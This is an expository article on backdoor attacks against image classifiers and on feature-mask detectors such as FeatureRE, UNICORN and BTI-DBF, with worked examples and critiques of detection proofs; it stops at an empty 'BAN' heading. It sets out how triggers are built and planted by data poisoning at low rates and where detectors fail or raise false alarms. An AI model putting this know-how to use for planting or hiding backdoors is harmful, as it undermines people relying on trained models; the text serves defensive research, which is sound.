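# Detecting backdoor triggers in image classifiers by separating trigger features from class features

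## How a backdoored image classifier works and what a detector can measure

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of an image classifier. The classifier still works normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains a particular pattern, the trigger, it outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance, the target class. Attackers usually do this by data poisoning, in which they add altered examples to the training set and the classifier learns the backdoor through ordinary training. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) set out the procedure that most later work follows in *BadNets*. They were concerned about people who pay someone else to train a network, or who download a trained one, and so can't control how it was trained. One of their networks classified traffic signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a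 speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Several methods try to find such a backdoor by sorting a network's internal features into two groups. The intrinsic features of the class "dog" reflect what dogs look like and push the network towards that label. In a backdoored network, the features that the trigger activates may also push it towards "dog". A detector that can estimate the intrinsic features and set them aside can then check whether any remaining features still produce "dog".

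### Fifty altered images

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, including dogs, trucks and frogs. Suppose an attacker picks "dog" as the target class, takes 50 pictures of other things, pastes the same 3×3-pixel patch at the same spot on each, and relabels them "dog". The poisoning rate, the share of training images the attacker has altered, is 0.1%. The 50 pictures have little in common apart from the patch, so training can fit their labels most easily by associating the patch with "dog".

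In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) ran this attack on ten networks, with random patches and random target classes. The attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying images that the network assigns to the target class, averaged 99.92%. Accuracy on clean test images averaged 91.59%, against 91.61% for ten networks trained on unpoisoned data, a difference too small to notice. Gu and colleagues had already concluded from their experiments on handwritten digits that good validation accuracy is no evidence that a network is free of backdoors, because a validation set contains only clean images.

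The example is an all-to-one attack, in which the trigger should redirect images of every other class to "dog". In a one-to-one attack, the attacker poisons images of a single source class, say trucks, and wants only trucks to be classified as dogs. The trigger may still work on other classes. When Yang and colleagues poisoned one source class with the 3×3 patch, again at 0.1%, the trigger redirected 92.16% of source-class images, but also 54.27% of images from classes they had not poisoned.

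Both versions are dirty-label attacks, because the attacker changes the labels. Anyone who looked through the training set might notice a truck labelled "dog". Clean-label poisoning avoids this by leaving every label correct. The attacker typically takes images that belong to the target class and alters them so that their natural content becomes a poor guide to the class, or so that they carry features of the trigger (Wang, Xiang et al., 2022, *MM-BD*). Defence researchers give clean-label attacks much less attention. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 defence papers and found that most tests use dirty-label attacks, and that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

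### The triggers

A patch trigger overwrites pixels. An additive trigger adds a small fixed change v to the image x and clips the result, x + v, to the allowed brightness range. A blended trigger mixes the image with the attacker's pattern u, so each pixel in the affected region becomes (1 − α)x + αu, where α is the mixing ratio. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 250 becomes 130. Setting α to 1 makes the blended trigger a patch.

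Other triggers have no fixed pattern to cut out and inspect. WaNet, for example, warps the image slightly. The attacker draws a small grid of random numbers, enlarges it to the size of the image and clips it, and the result determines how far each part of the image shifts (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023, *SoK*).

The table lists the eight triggers that Yang and colleagues used in their main all-to-one experiments on CIFAR-10. They looked for the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a success rate of about 90%, to make detection as hard as possible.

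| Trigger | Change to the image | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets patch | Overwrites a 3×3 square with a random pattern | 0.1% | 99.92% |
| Chessboard | Adds a faint chessboard, 3 brightness levels out of 255, to the whole image | 0.5% | 99.94% |
| One-pixel | Changes a single pixel by 75 levels out of 255 | 0.5% | 91.28% |
| Blend | Mixes a 3×3 pattern into the image at a ratio of 0.2 | 5.0% | 96.86% |
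| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 5.0% | 84.46% |
| Input-aware (IAD) | Adds a small noise pattern computed afresh for each image | 5.0% | 91.68% |
| Label-consistent (LC) | Adversarially distorts training images of the target class and keeps their correct labels | 5.0% | 88.52% |
| Bpp | Reduces the number of colour levels (quantisation) and dithers the result | 1.0% | 99.58% |

Outside this table, "Blend" often means a pattern spread faintly over the whole picture, so results for a trigger of that name don't always describe the same attack. The 5% rate also means something different for the label-consistent attack than for the others, because the attacker can alter only pictures of the target class. That class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the 2,500 altered images are half of its training images.

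### Features, logits and angles

We can split an image classifier f at any inner layer into two parts. The feature extractor h is everything up to the split, and the head c is the rest, so f(x) = c(h(x)). The feature vector h(x) is the list of numbers that the extractor produces for image x. It has hundreds or thousands of entries in a real network, but three are enough for an example.

A simple example is a network that only tells dogs from trucks. The first entry of h(x) responds to fur, the second to wheels and the third to the attacker's patch. The head computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The logit for "dog" is 2 × fur + 3 × patch, and the logit for "truck" is 2 × wheels. A clean truck with feature vector (0, 2, 0) gets 0 for "dog" and 4 for "truck". Adding the patch changes the vector to (0, 2, 2). "Truck" still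 gets 4 because the wheels are still there, but "dog" now gets 6, so the network predicts "dog".

Training and most detectors use cross-entropy, which measures how badly the network's output fits a given label. The network turns its logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the label's probability. For the patched truck, the probability of "dog" is 0.88, so the cross-entropy is 0.13 for the label "dog" and 2.13 for "truck". A detector that searches for a change that pushes images towards some class usually does so by lowering the cross-entropy for that class's label.

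Two clean dog images might have the feature vectors (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0), the second perhaps showing a dog beside a car. Their span, the set of all vectors obtained by scaling the two and adding the results, consists of every vector of the form (a, b, 0). The span of a class's clean feature vectors is its class subspace. The patch direction (0, 0, 1) lies outside the dog class subspace. It is also orthogonal (at right angles) to every vector in that subspace, because their inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products, is zero.

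Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. The two dogs have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The patched truck and the second dog have a cosine similarity of 0.22, which corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees. The head classifies the patched truck as a dog although its features hardly resemble a dog's, and the detectors are designed to exploit this mismatch.

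Some real networks come close to this example. In their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons barely changed. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the changes that ten attacks made to the image, the features and the network's parameters. They found that WaNet and Bpp, which barely change the image, can still cause clear changes inside the network. But attacks designed to keep poisoned and clean feature vectors close together changed the features only slightly, though they often worked less reliably. A detector therefore cannot rely on finding an entry that responds only to the trigger, since an attacker has reason to avoid creating one.

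A more immediate difficulty is that a defender normally has no images with the trigger to compare with images without it. Both groups of researchers could make this comparison because they had made the trigger themselves.

### What the defender has

The detectors discussed here mostly work after training. The defender has the finished network, including its weights, and a clean set of a few correctly labelled images per class, collected independently. Yang and colleagues use ten per class for most of their tests. The defender doesn't have the training set, so can't search it for fifty mislabelled trucks. To make the problem realistic, Wang and colleagues also assume that the defender doesn't know whether there has been an attack, knows nothing about the trigger, and has no other network for the same task that is known to be clean. A defender who had such a network could simply use it instead.

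Defenders fairly commonly have a trained classifier but not its training data. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) gives the examples of a phone app on millions of devices, whose users never had the training data, and old systems whose training data has been lost. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defences work after training. They object to this imbalance because a defence at this stage starts after the attack has already succeeded.

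A model-level detector examines the network once, before anyone relies on it, and should report whether there is a backdoor and which class is the target. An input-level detector runs alongside a network in use and decides about each incoming image; *TED++* (2025), which describes one such detector, compares it to a firewall. Input-level detection has a large advantage because the image contains the trigger when an attack happens. A model-level detector has to rely on whatever traces the trigger left in the weights, but it can detect the backdoor before the attacker has used it.

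### An extreme value and what can produce it

Without a trigger to test, a model-level detector has to treat every class as a possible target and measure how easily something can push the network towards it. The resulting number for each class is the detection statistic. Wang and colleagues, for instance, search for an input, not necessarily a recognisable one, that maximises the margin, which is the logit of the class under test minus the largest logit among the others. Other detectors use trigger inversion, which reconstructs a possible trigger by optimisation, and measure how small that trigger can be. Xiang and colleagues look for the smallest change that moves most images of one class into another, and expect it to be smaller for the attacked pair of classes than for an ordinary pair.

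A maximum margin of 40 might be high for one network and low for another, and there is no clean network for comparison, so the detector compares the classes with each other. If nine classes of a network reach margins between 20 and 30 and "dog" reaches 70, "dog" is an outlier and the detector reports it as the likely target.

The comparison assumes that classes without a backdoor are roughly alike, and they may not be. A class that looks very different from all others, or that has one unmistakable feature, can reach a huge margin because the network recognises it so confidently, which causes a false alarm on a clean network. In a backdoored network, such a class can hide the real target, since the target's margin of 70 no longer stands out if this class naturally reaches 65. Detectors that look for small changes have trouble with pairs of classes that are easy to confuse, because a small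 change is enough to turn one into the other. Xiang and colleagues correct for this using how often the network confuses the pair.

Yang and colleagues tested the maximum-margin detector five times on each of ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, and it raised a false alarm in 14% of trials. On clean networks for a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet, a set of more varied photographs, the rate was 22%. They attribute the false alarms to distinctive classes, which is plausible, but these rates don't establish the cause.

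A backdoor can also be too weak to produce an outlier. With few poisoned images or a faint trigger, the network may learn just enough for the attack to work, and the trigger then adds little to the target class's statistic compared with the class's intrinsic features. With an all-to-one chessboard trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the maximum-margin detector found the attack and identified the correct target in every trial. With the one-to-one version at 0.2%, it did so in only 32% of trials, although the attack still succeeded on 90.53% of the images it was meant for. Both the poisoning rate and the number of source classes changed between the two tests, so the drop can't be attributed to the rate alone. Wang and colleagues had proposed the maximum margin as a signature of any attack with a sufficiently high success rate, but this result suggests that 90% isn't always high enough.

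Yang and colleagues trace both failures to the same cause. An untouched class's statistic comes entirely from its intrinsic features, while the target class's statistic also includes the trigger's contribution. The detector compares only these totals, and the contribution from intrinsic features, which varies between classes even without a backdoor, can easily be larger than the trigger's.

This suggests subtracting the contribution of the class's natural features before making the comparison. The defender can't observe the trigger but has clean images of every class, which show the features each class naturally uses. In the dog-and-truck network, suppose the search may use only directions orthogonal to the clean images of the class under test. Then no allowed direction can raise the "truck" logit, however distinctive trucks may be, but the patch entry can still raise the "dog" logit, with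 its weight of 3.

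## A linear classifier: removing the span of a class's clean samples

Yang and colleagues prove that this restriction works for a linear classifier. Under their assumptions, the detection statistic drops to exactly zero for every untouched class but stays above zero for the target class, so even a very weak backdoor would stand out. The proof is short and correct, but the assumptions are more of a problem, and one of them fails for standard versions of the classifiers they name as examples.

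### The derivation

A linear classifier has no inner layers, so its feature vector h(x) is the list of pixel values of the image x, followed by a constant 1. Its head computes the logit of class k as the inner product wₖ · h(x), where wₖ is a vector of weights. The constant gives each class a positive or negative offset that is the same for every image.

Yang and colleagues assume that the weights of an untouched class are a sum of that class's own training samples, each multiplied by a number γ that is zero or positive:

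wₖ = γ₁h(x₁) + γ₂h(x₂) + … + γₙh(xₙ)

The weights of the target class t have this form too, plus one more term from the attack. Let b be the feature vector of a poisoned sample, say a truck with the patch that the attacker relabelled "dog". Then

wₜ = γ₁h(x₁) + γ₂h(x₂) + … + γₙh(xₙ) + βb, with β > 0

They also assume that b lies outside the span of the target's clean samples, because b began as an image of another class. A picture of a truck generally isn't a weighted sum of pictures of dogs, and adding a patch doesn't usually make it one.

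The detector in the proof is simpler than the maximum-margin detector because it doesn't use the logits of the other classes. For each class, it searches for the vector z of length 1 that gives the highest logit, wₖ · z. Without the limit on length, the logit would have no maximum, since doubling z doubles it. The best z points in the same direction as wₖ, so the maximum logit is the length of wₖ. The detector is therefore comparing the lengths of the classes' weight vectors, and a distinctive class can have a weight vector as long as the target class's.

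Suppose that z must also be orthogonal to every clean training sample of the class under test. For an untouched class, wₖ · z is a sum of terms γᵢ(h(xᵢ) · z), each of which is zero, so the maximum logit is zero.

For the target class, the clean samples drop out in the same way, leaving βb · z. The vector βb is the sum of a part inside the class subspace and a part orthogonal to it. The first part contributes nothing because z is orthogonal to the subspace. The highest logit the search can reach is therefore the length of the second part, which is greater than zero because b lies outside the subspace.

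The size of β hardly affects detection. If the attacker weakens the backdoor so that β falls to a hundredth of its value, the target's statistic also falls to a hundredth, but it is still the only one above zero. Detection works only if the other classes' statistics are exactly zero, or at least very close to it.

The proof also doesn't use the condition that the γs are nonnegative. It requires only that the weights of an untouched class lie in the span of that class's samples.

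### Three numbers per image

An example that has three features and ignores the constant shows the benefit and a limitation. The source class has the clean sample (1, 0, 0) with a coefficient of 3, so its weights are (3, 0, 0). The target class has the clean sample (0, 2, 0) and the poisoned sample (1, 0, 1), each with a coefficient of 1, so its weights are (1, 2, 1).

The maximum logit is 3 for the source class and √6, or about 2.45, for the target class. A detector that looks for an unusually high maximum logit would be more likely to flag the source class.

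Under the orthogonality condition, the first entry of z must be zero when the detector tests the source class. This removes all of (3, 0, 0), so the maximum logit is 0. When the detector tests the target class, the second entry of z must be zero. This leaves (1, 0, 1), so the maximum logit is the length of that vector, √2, or about 1.41. Only the target class now has a positive maximum logit.

But the search has found (1, 0, 1), a truck with a patch on it. This is the source image (1, 0, 0) plus the trigger (0, 0, 1) in equal amounts, so its cosine similarity with the trigger is only 0.71. A defender can identify the target class from it, but a trigger reconstructed from it would also contain truck features.

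More poisoned samples help, because they all share the trigger while their other content varies. Suppose 50 poisoned samples have equal coefficients, and their source images have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other and to the target's clean samples. The trigger parts add up to a vector of length 50, while the source images add up to one of length √50, or about 7, so the cosine similarity between the remainder and the trigger is 0.99. Real photographs are far from orthogonal to each other, so they would cancel less well, especially if they all came from one source class.

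A mislabelled sample without a trigger also leaves a remainder. If someone accidentally labelled an ordinary truck "dog", b would be (1, 0, 0) and the target's statistic would be 1. A positive value therefore shows only that the class's weights have a component outside the span of its clean samples. If every class had a few accidental labelling errors, no class would have a statistic of zero.

### Too many clean samples, or too few

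Suppose the target class has a second clean sample, (0, 1, 1). Subtracting half of (0, 2, 0) from it gives the trigger, (0, 0, 1), so the class subspace contains the trigger direction even though neither clean sample points in that direction. Any z orthogonal to both samples has zeros in its second and third entries, so only (1, 0, 0) remains of the poisoned sample.

The poisoned sample is still outside the span, as the proof requires, and the target's statistic is still positive, at 1. But that value now comes entirely from the source image, and the search returns a plain truck, just as it would for the labelling error. So requiring b to lie outside the span doesn't guarantee that the detector has found anything related to the trigger. That would require the trigger itself to lie at least partly outside the span.

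With enough clean samples, the span contains even b. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers, or 3,073 with the constant. Each class has 5,000 training images. If 3,073 of them are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, they span the entire space, including every possible poisoned sample. No vector of length 1 is then orthogonal to the span, so the search has no candidates for the target class or any other.

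Whether this happens depends on the images, since photographs resemble each other and many of the directions in their span are very weak. A defender could remove only the strong directions, but then the weights of an untouched class would no longer vanish completely.

In practice the defender has only about ten clean images per class, and these span at most ten of the 3,073 dimensions. The remaining dimensions can contain a trigger, but also many of the class's own features. For example, an untouched class might have the training samples (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) and weights (2, 2, 0). A defender who has both samples gets a statistic of 0, but one who has only the first is left with (0, 2, 0) and a statistic of 2. That is higher than the 1.41 of the backdoored class in the earlier example, so it could easily cause a false alarm.

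Ten images may still be enough to remove most of a class's weights. Suppose the weights are the average of all the class's training images, and that a typical image is as far from this average as the average is from zero. The average of ten randomly chosen images is then typically about 1/√10, or 0.32, times the length of the weights away from them. Since this average lies in the span of the ten images, the part of the weights outside the span can't be longer than that. The orthogonality condition would then remove at least about two thirds of an untouched class's maximum logit. That could be very useful against a moderately strong backdoor, but a weak one might be smaller than the third that remains.

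Adding clean images shrinks this remainder but also brings the span closer to containing the trigger, so more clean data isn't always better for a linear classifier on raw pixels.

### Samples from the other classes

All of this assumes that a class's weights are built from its own samples. Yang and colleagues write that this holds, for example, for a multiclass linear support vector machine and a multiclass version of the perceptron. A support vector machine is trained to separate the classes by a clear margin while keeping its weights small. A perceptron goes through the training samples one at a time and corrects its weights after each mistake.

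In the three-feature example, the backdoor fails even on the sample used to train it. With weights (3, 0, 0) for the source class and (1, 2, 1) for the target, the poisoned sample (1, 0, 1) gets logits of 3 and 2, so the classifier still assigns it to the source class. The obvious correction is to subtract the poisoned sample from the source class's weights, which makes them (2, 0, −1). The logits are now 1 and 2, and the attack succeeds. But the source class's weights now include a sample labeled as another class, so removing the span of (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 0, −1), which has length 1 instead of 0.

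Standard training methods routinely make this kind of subtraction. When the usual multiclass perceptron misclassifies a sample, it adds the sample to the weights of the correct class and subtracts it from the weights of the predicted class. In *Ultraconservative Online Algorithms for Multiclass Problems*, Crammer and Singer (2003) studied a family of such methods, which adjust the weights of the wrong classes that outscore the correct one.

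The multiclass support vector machine that Crammer and Singer (2001) introduced in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines* has the same property. It penalizes any training sample whose own class's logit does not exceed every other class's by at least 1. *A Sequential Dual Method for Large Scale Multi-Class Linear SVMs* (Keerthi, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2008) writes the solution for each class's weights as a weighted sum of all training samples, including those of other classes. A sample's coefficient is zero or positive for its own class and zero or negative for every other class, and its coefficients across all classes sum to zero. So a sample with a positive coefficient for its own class has a negative coefficient for at least one other.

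This is incompatible with the form that Yang and colleagues assume for the weights. Because each sample's coefficients add up to zero, the weight vectors of all the classes also add up to zero. The last entry of each weight vector belongs to the constant, which is 1 for every sample, so in the assumed form the last entry of a class's weights is the sum of its coefficients. None of these sums is negative, and the target's is positive because β is positive. The last entries therefore add up to more than zero, when they should add up to exactly zero. So no support vector machine of this type, trained on the vectors used in the proof, has weights of the assumed form.

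Training a separate support vector machine for each class doesn't avoid the difficulty, because each one uses the other classes' samples as negative examples. The assumption holds for a much cruder classifier that uses the average of each class's training images as its weights.

### What replaces the exact zero

When a class's weights include samples of other classes, the orthogonality condition removes only the part of the weights in the span of the class's own samples. The statistic of an untouched class is then zero only if the other classes' contributions also lie in that span.

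For example, suppose there are ten classes with one training sample each, and the ten samples have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Again ignoring the constant, Crammer and Singer's machine gives each class a weight of 0.9 on its own sample and −0.1 on each of the other nine, if the penalty for shortfalls is high enough. Removing a class's own sample then lowers its maximum logit from 0.95 to 0.30.

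We now add one poisoned sample with the target's label. It is the source class's sample plus a trigger of length 1 that is orthogonal to everything else. The old weights don't change, and the trigger gets a weight of 1 in the target class, −1 in the source class and 0 elsewhere.

| Class | Weight on the trigger | Maximum logit | After removing the class's own sample | The same, if z has no negative entries |
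| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 1 | 1.38 | 1.04 | 1 |
| Source | −1 | 1.38 | 1.04 | −0.1 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0 |

The condition still achieves much of its purpose. It raises the ratio of the target's statistic to that of an unaffected class from 1.5 to 3.5. What remains of the target's weights is also nearly pure trigger, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. This is because the machine subtracts the clean source image, which prevents the exact zero but also cancels most of the truck.

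However, the source class is now exactly as suspicious as the target. Training moved the poisoned sample from the source to the target by raising the trigger's weight in the target and lowering it by the same amount in the source. Since z may have negative entries, the search can choose the negative of the trigger, which raises the source's logit as much as the trigger raises the target's. The detector would correctly report a problem but couldn't identify which of the two classes is the target.

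Pixel values can't be negative, and when neither the samples nor z have negative entries, the inner product of z with any sample is zero or more. An untouched class's own samples contribute nothing to its logit, because z is orthogonal to them. The other classes' samples contribute zero or less, because their coefficients in that class's weights are never positive. The maximum logit of an untouched class therefore can't be above zero. The target's maximum logit can be, because the poisoned sample has a positive coefficient in the target's weights. In the last column of the table, only the target's maximum logit is above zero.

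This argument also partly applies to deep networks. Cross-entropy training updates the final layer similarly, adding an image's feature vector to the weights of its labelled class and subtracting portions of it from the weights of the others. The coefficients therefore have the right signs, apart from what remains of the random initial weights. Many networks set negative features to zero before that layer, so the features have no negative entries either.

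A nonnegative vector is orthogonal to a clean sample only if it is zero wherever that sample is positive. Across ten photographs, nearly every pixel is positive at least once, so almost no pixels are left to search. Inner features are zero more often, but a few images of a class may still activate most of the features that the trigger uses. For deep networks, Yang and colleagues therefore drop the strict orthogonality condition. They first select the class's features with a learned mask, then penalize overlap with them.

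## FeatureRE, UNICORN, BTI-DBF and BAN: one feature mask for all classes

A soft mask m gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. The product h(x) ⊙ m multiplies each entry of the feature vector h(x) by its weight, which keeps features with weights near 1 and suppresses those with weights near 0. Multiplying by the complement, 1 − m, does the opposite, and the two products add up to h(x).

Detectors were learning such masks three years before Yang and colleagues used them. The earliest, FeatureRE and UNICORN, used the mask to pick out the trigger features and had to run a new search for every possible target class. BTI-DBF and BAN instead learn one mask for the natural features of all classes and treat the features it leaves out as suspicious.

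### FeatureRE: a trigger as fixed feature values

Most trigger inversion follows Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that looks for a patch. It replaces an image x with (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t, where the mask m selects pixels and t is the pattern placed there. It then searches for a small mask that makes the classifier assign images to the class being tested. No small patch can reproduce WaNet's warping or a photo filter, because these change nearly every pixel, and do so differently in each image.

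Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the same formula from the pixels to the features. Their method, FeatureRE, gives the head c the vector

(1 − m) ⊙ h(x) + m ⊙ t

in place of h(x). The attacker wants the trigger to work whatever else the image shows. There should therefore be a few features that produce the target class once they take certain values, regardless of the other features. In the dog-and-truck network, whose features are fur, wheels and patch, m = (0, 0, 1) and t = (0, 0, 2) turn a clean truck (0, 2, 0) into (0, 2, 2), and the head classifies it as a dog. The vectors whose third entry is 2 form a plane. In a larger feature space the equivalent of a plane is a hyperplane, and FeatureRE's central claim is that triggered images lie close to one. (With several masked features, the set is strictly an intersection of hyperplanes.)

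To support this claim, Wang and colleagues put six kinds of backdoor into ResNet18, a common 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. They selected the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor and plotted the combined size of their activations for clean and triggered images. Most triggered images had a similar value, while clean images didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they used the real trigger to choose the neurons, so some difference was bound to appear. Two images can also have the same combined size with quite different individual values.

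A defender has to find m and t without the trigger, and a low cross-entropy for the target class isn't enough to identify them. In the dog-and-truck network, m = (1, 0, 0) and t = (3, 0, 0) change only fur, which is a dog feature and not part of the trigger. The network still classifies the truck as a dog, because the new vector (3, 2, 0) gets 6 for "dog" and 4 for "truck".

FeatureRE therefore trains a second network F that alters images, and sets t to the average of the altered images' masked features instead of choosing t freely. Each altered image must stay close to the original, the masked features must vary little across altered images, and by default the mask may cover at most 5% of the features. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the last convolutional layer has 512 × 4 × 4 = 8,192 features, so 5% is about 410.

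The search alternates between improving F and improving m, for up to 400 rounds per pair of source and target class. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the resulting F and m send more than 80% of images to the target. Because this threshold is fixed, a distinctive class with an even higher percentage can't prevent the real target from being detected. However, none of the three limits refers to what the class naturally looks like. If F can add faint fur to a truck and a few fur features are enough for "dog", the search may still settle on those features.

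In Wang and colleagues' tests, FeatureRE's detection accuracy averaged 93% across seven attacks and four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB traffic signs, and a subset of ImageNet photographs. Most of the data-poisoning attacks used a poisoning rate of 5%. On ResNet18 networks, FeatureRE was correct in 95% of cases for BadNets and WaNet, and in 85% for a clean-label attack. Its developers suspect that the clean-label attack mixes trigger features with natural ones.

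### UNICORN: learning where the trigger is simple

A year later the same group proposed a more general search. In *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), a trigger is still a mask and a pattern, but in a representation of the image that the attacker may have chosen. A function φ converts the image to this representation, the pattern goes in there, and the inverse function converts the result back:

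φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

For a patch, φ leaves the image unchanged. For a colour filter, φ would have to map the image to a representation in which the filter changes only a few values. The defender doesn't know φ, so UNICORN trains one network to approximate it and another to approximate its inverse, while optimising m and t jointly with both. Applying the two networks in sequence must nearly reproduce the original image, the mask may cover up to 10% of the new representation, and the altered image must look similar to the original.

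A search this flexible can easily find changes that fool a network without a backdoor. UNICORN therefore also tests the features. It learns a second mask, m′, which covers about 10% of the features, and combines two images. Let F(x) be an image with the candidate trigger and x′ a different, clean image. The vector

m′ ⊙ h(F(x)) + (1 − m′) ⊙ h(x′)

takes the masked features from the first and the rest from the second, and the head must still classify it as the target. With m′ = (0, 0, 1), the patched truck (0, 2, 2) and another truck (0, 1, 0) combine into (0, 1, 2), which gets 6 for "dog" and 2 for "truck". Wang and colleagues checked the idea on a ResNet18 with a real patch trigger. When they kept the features most sensitive to the trigger and took the others from 100 random clean images, 95.32% of the combinations still led to the target class.

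Natural features can pass this test too. If the candidate trigger adds fur, copying the fur feature into the second truck gives (3, 1, 0), which also scores 6 for "dog" and 2 for "truck". The test shows that a few features are enough to determine the class, which can be true of a class without a backdoor.

The requirement still helps the search considerably. On EfficientNet-B0 networks for CIFAR-10, the reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 94.25% of images when the search used the requirement and 64.56% when it didn't. But the requirement helps little without the learned representation. When Wang and colleagues added it to Neural Cleanse for a photo-filter attack, detection accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 55.0%.

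UNICORN flags a network if the trigger it reconstructs for any class works on more than 90% of images. The main detection test used ten clean images per class and, for each attack, 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. UNICORN classified 95.0% of the networks correctly for the patch attack, 97.5% for the filter attack and 92.5% for WaNet, compared with 95.0%, 52.5% and 67.5% for Neural Cleanse. The patch and filter attacks poisoned 5% of the training images. A poisoning rate describes WaNet less well because its attacker also controls the training process.

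### BTI-DBF: natural features first

FeatureRE and UNICORN both begin with the trigger features, about which the defender knows least. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, reversed the order. Their method, BTI-DBF, first uses the clean images to find the natural features. It looks for a mask with which the head recognises the images correctly from the kept features and fails on the complement. With L for the cross-entropy and y for an image's correct label, the mask minimises the sum over the clean images of

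L(c(h(x) ⊙ m), y) − L(c(h(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

The first term is small if the kept features are enough to recognise the image. The cross-entropy for the complement is subtracted, so a higher value lowers the loss.

BTI-DBF then trains a generator G that alters images, minimising

‖(h(x) − h(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(h(x) − h(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

under a limit on how far G(x) may be from x. In other words, G should leave the natural features alone and change the others as much as possible. With the mask (1, 1, 0) in the dog-and-truck network, it can do this by adding the patch. Neither formula mentions a target class, so one search covers all classes. The defender classifies the generated images afterwards and takes the most common label as the target. On CIFAR-10 this needed about a minute, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

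Xu and colleagues tested ten backdoored ResNet18 networks per attack on CIFAR-10, five times each, with a clean set equal in size to 5% of the training data. BTI-DBF found the right target in every trial for BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack (IAD) and the label-consistent attack, and in 98% of trials for Bpp. When they ran UNICORN, it found the target in 18% of trials for IAD and 34% for Bpp. When they set BTI-DBF's mask to zero, so that the generator changed the features as much as it could, its rate fell to 68% for BadNets and 22% for IAD. With the mask, BTI-DBF found the target in at least 94% of trials on GTSRB and on 100 classes of ImageNet. The only poisoning rate they give is 5%, for additional networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet.

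All of these trials used backdoored networks. The images generated for a clean network also have a most common label, so finding the right target in every trial doesn't show that BTI-DBF can tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

The choice of layer also matters. When the network was split at its 11th layer instead of its last convolutional layer, the 17th, the rate fell from 100% to 20% for WaNet and 32% for IAD, but only to 94% for BadNets. A small patch may already be a clear feature early in the network, while a warp probably takes more layers to recognise.

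### When the complement misleads

BTI-DBF's mask objective doesn't always separate the features. An example with one image and two features, a = 3 and b = 1, shows why. The head has two classes, and the logit of the wrong class is always 0.

Suppose the logit of the correct class is 2a − 2b, so b lowers it. The mask (1, 0) keeps only a, which gives a logit of 6 and a cross-entropy of 0.002. Its complement keeps only b, which gives a logit of −2 and a cross-entropy of 2.13. The objective is the first cross-entropy minus the second, or −2.12. The mask (1, 1) keeps both features, which gives a logit of 4 and a cross-entropy of 0.02. Its complement is empty, so both classes get a logit of 0 and the cross-entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. The objective is then −0.67. It is lower for (1, 0), so minimising it separates the two features.

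If the logit is instead 2a + 2b, the mask (1, 0) still leaves b in the complement, but b now supports the correct class. The complement has a logit of 2 and a cross-entropy of only 0.13, so the objective is −0.12. The mask (1, 1) gives a lower objective, −0.69. The best mask therefore keeps both features and fails to separate them.

| Logit of the correct class | Objective for (1, 0) | Objective for (1, 1) | Preferred mask |
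| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2a − 2b | −2.12 | −0.67 | (1, 0) |
| 2a + 2b | −0.12 | −0.69 | (1, 1) |

For a linear head with two classes and no constant offset, this generalises to the rule that a mask beats a mask of all ones if and only if the features it leaves out (the complement), taken together, favour the wrong class. The logits of the kept features and the complement add up to the logit of the full vector. If the complement's logit is negative, the kept logit is higher than the full one and the complement's cross-entropy is above 0.69, so both terms are better than with all ones. If the complement's logit is zero or positive, neither term is better.

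In a well-trained clean network, most features help classify most images, so leaving any out does little to improve the objective. A backdoor can change this, but only if the trigger features are slightly active on clean images. For example, if a patch feature responds slightly to an ordinary truck, it pushes the prediction towards "dog", and leaving that feature out improves the objective.

If the trigger feature is exactly zero on every clean image, its mask entry doesn't affect the objective, because zero times any weight is zero. The entry therefore stays at its initial value. BTI-DBF initializes the mask to zero, so the trigger feature ends up in the complement by default, along with any natural feature that is zero on all of the defender's images.

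Starting the mask at zero also delays a collapse. In the second example, 20 steps of ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 move the mask only from (0, 0) to about (0.30, 0.10). This mask still ranks a above b, although the best mask is (1, 1). BTI-DBF uses this step size and 20 iterations, but an iteration can include several steps on different batches of images, so its mask may move much further.

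If the mask collapses completely to all ones, the second term of the generator's objective disappears, and the first is smallest when the features don't change at all. The ideal generator then returns the image unaltered, so the rest of the method can't find a trigger.

### BAN: a penalty on the size of the mask

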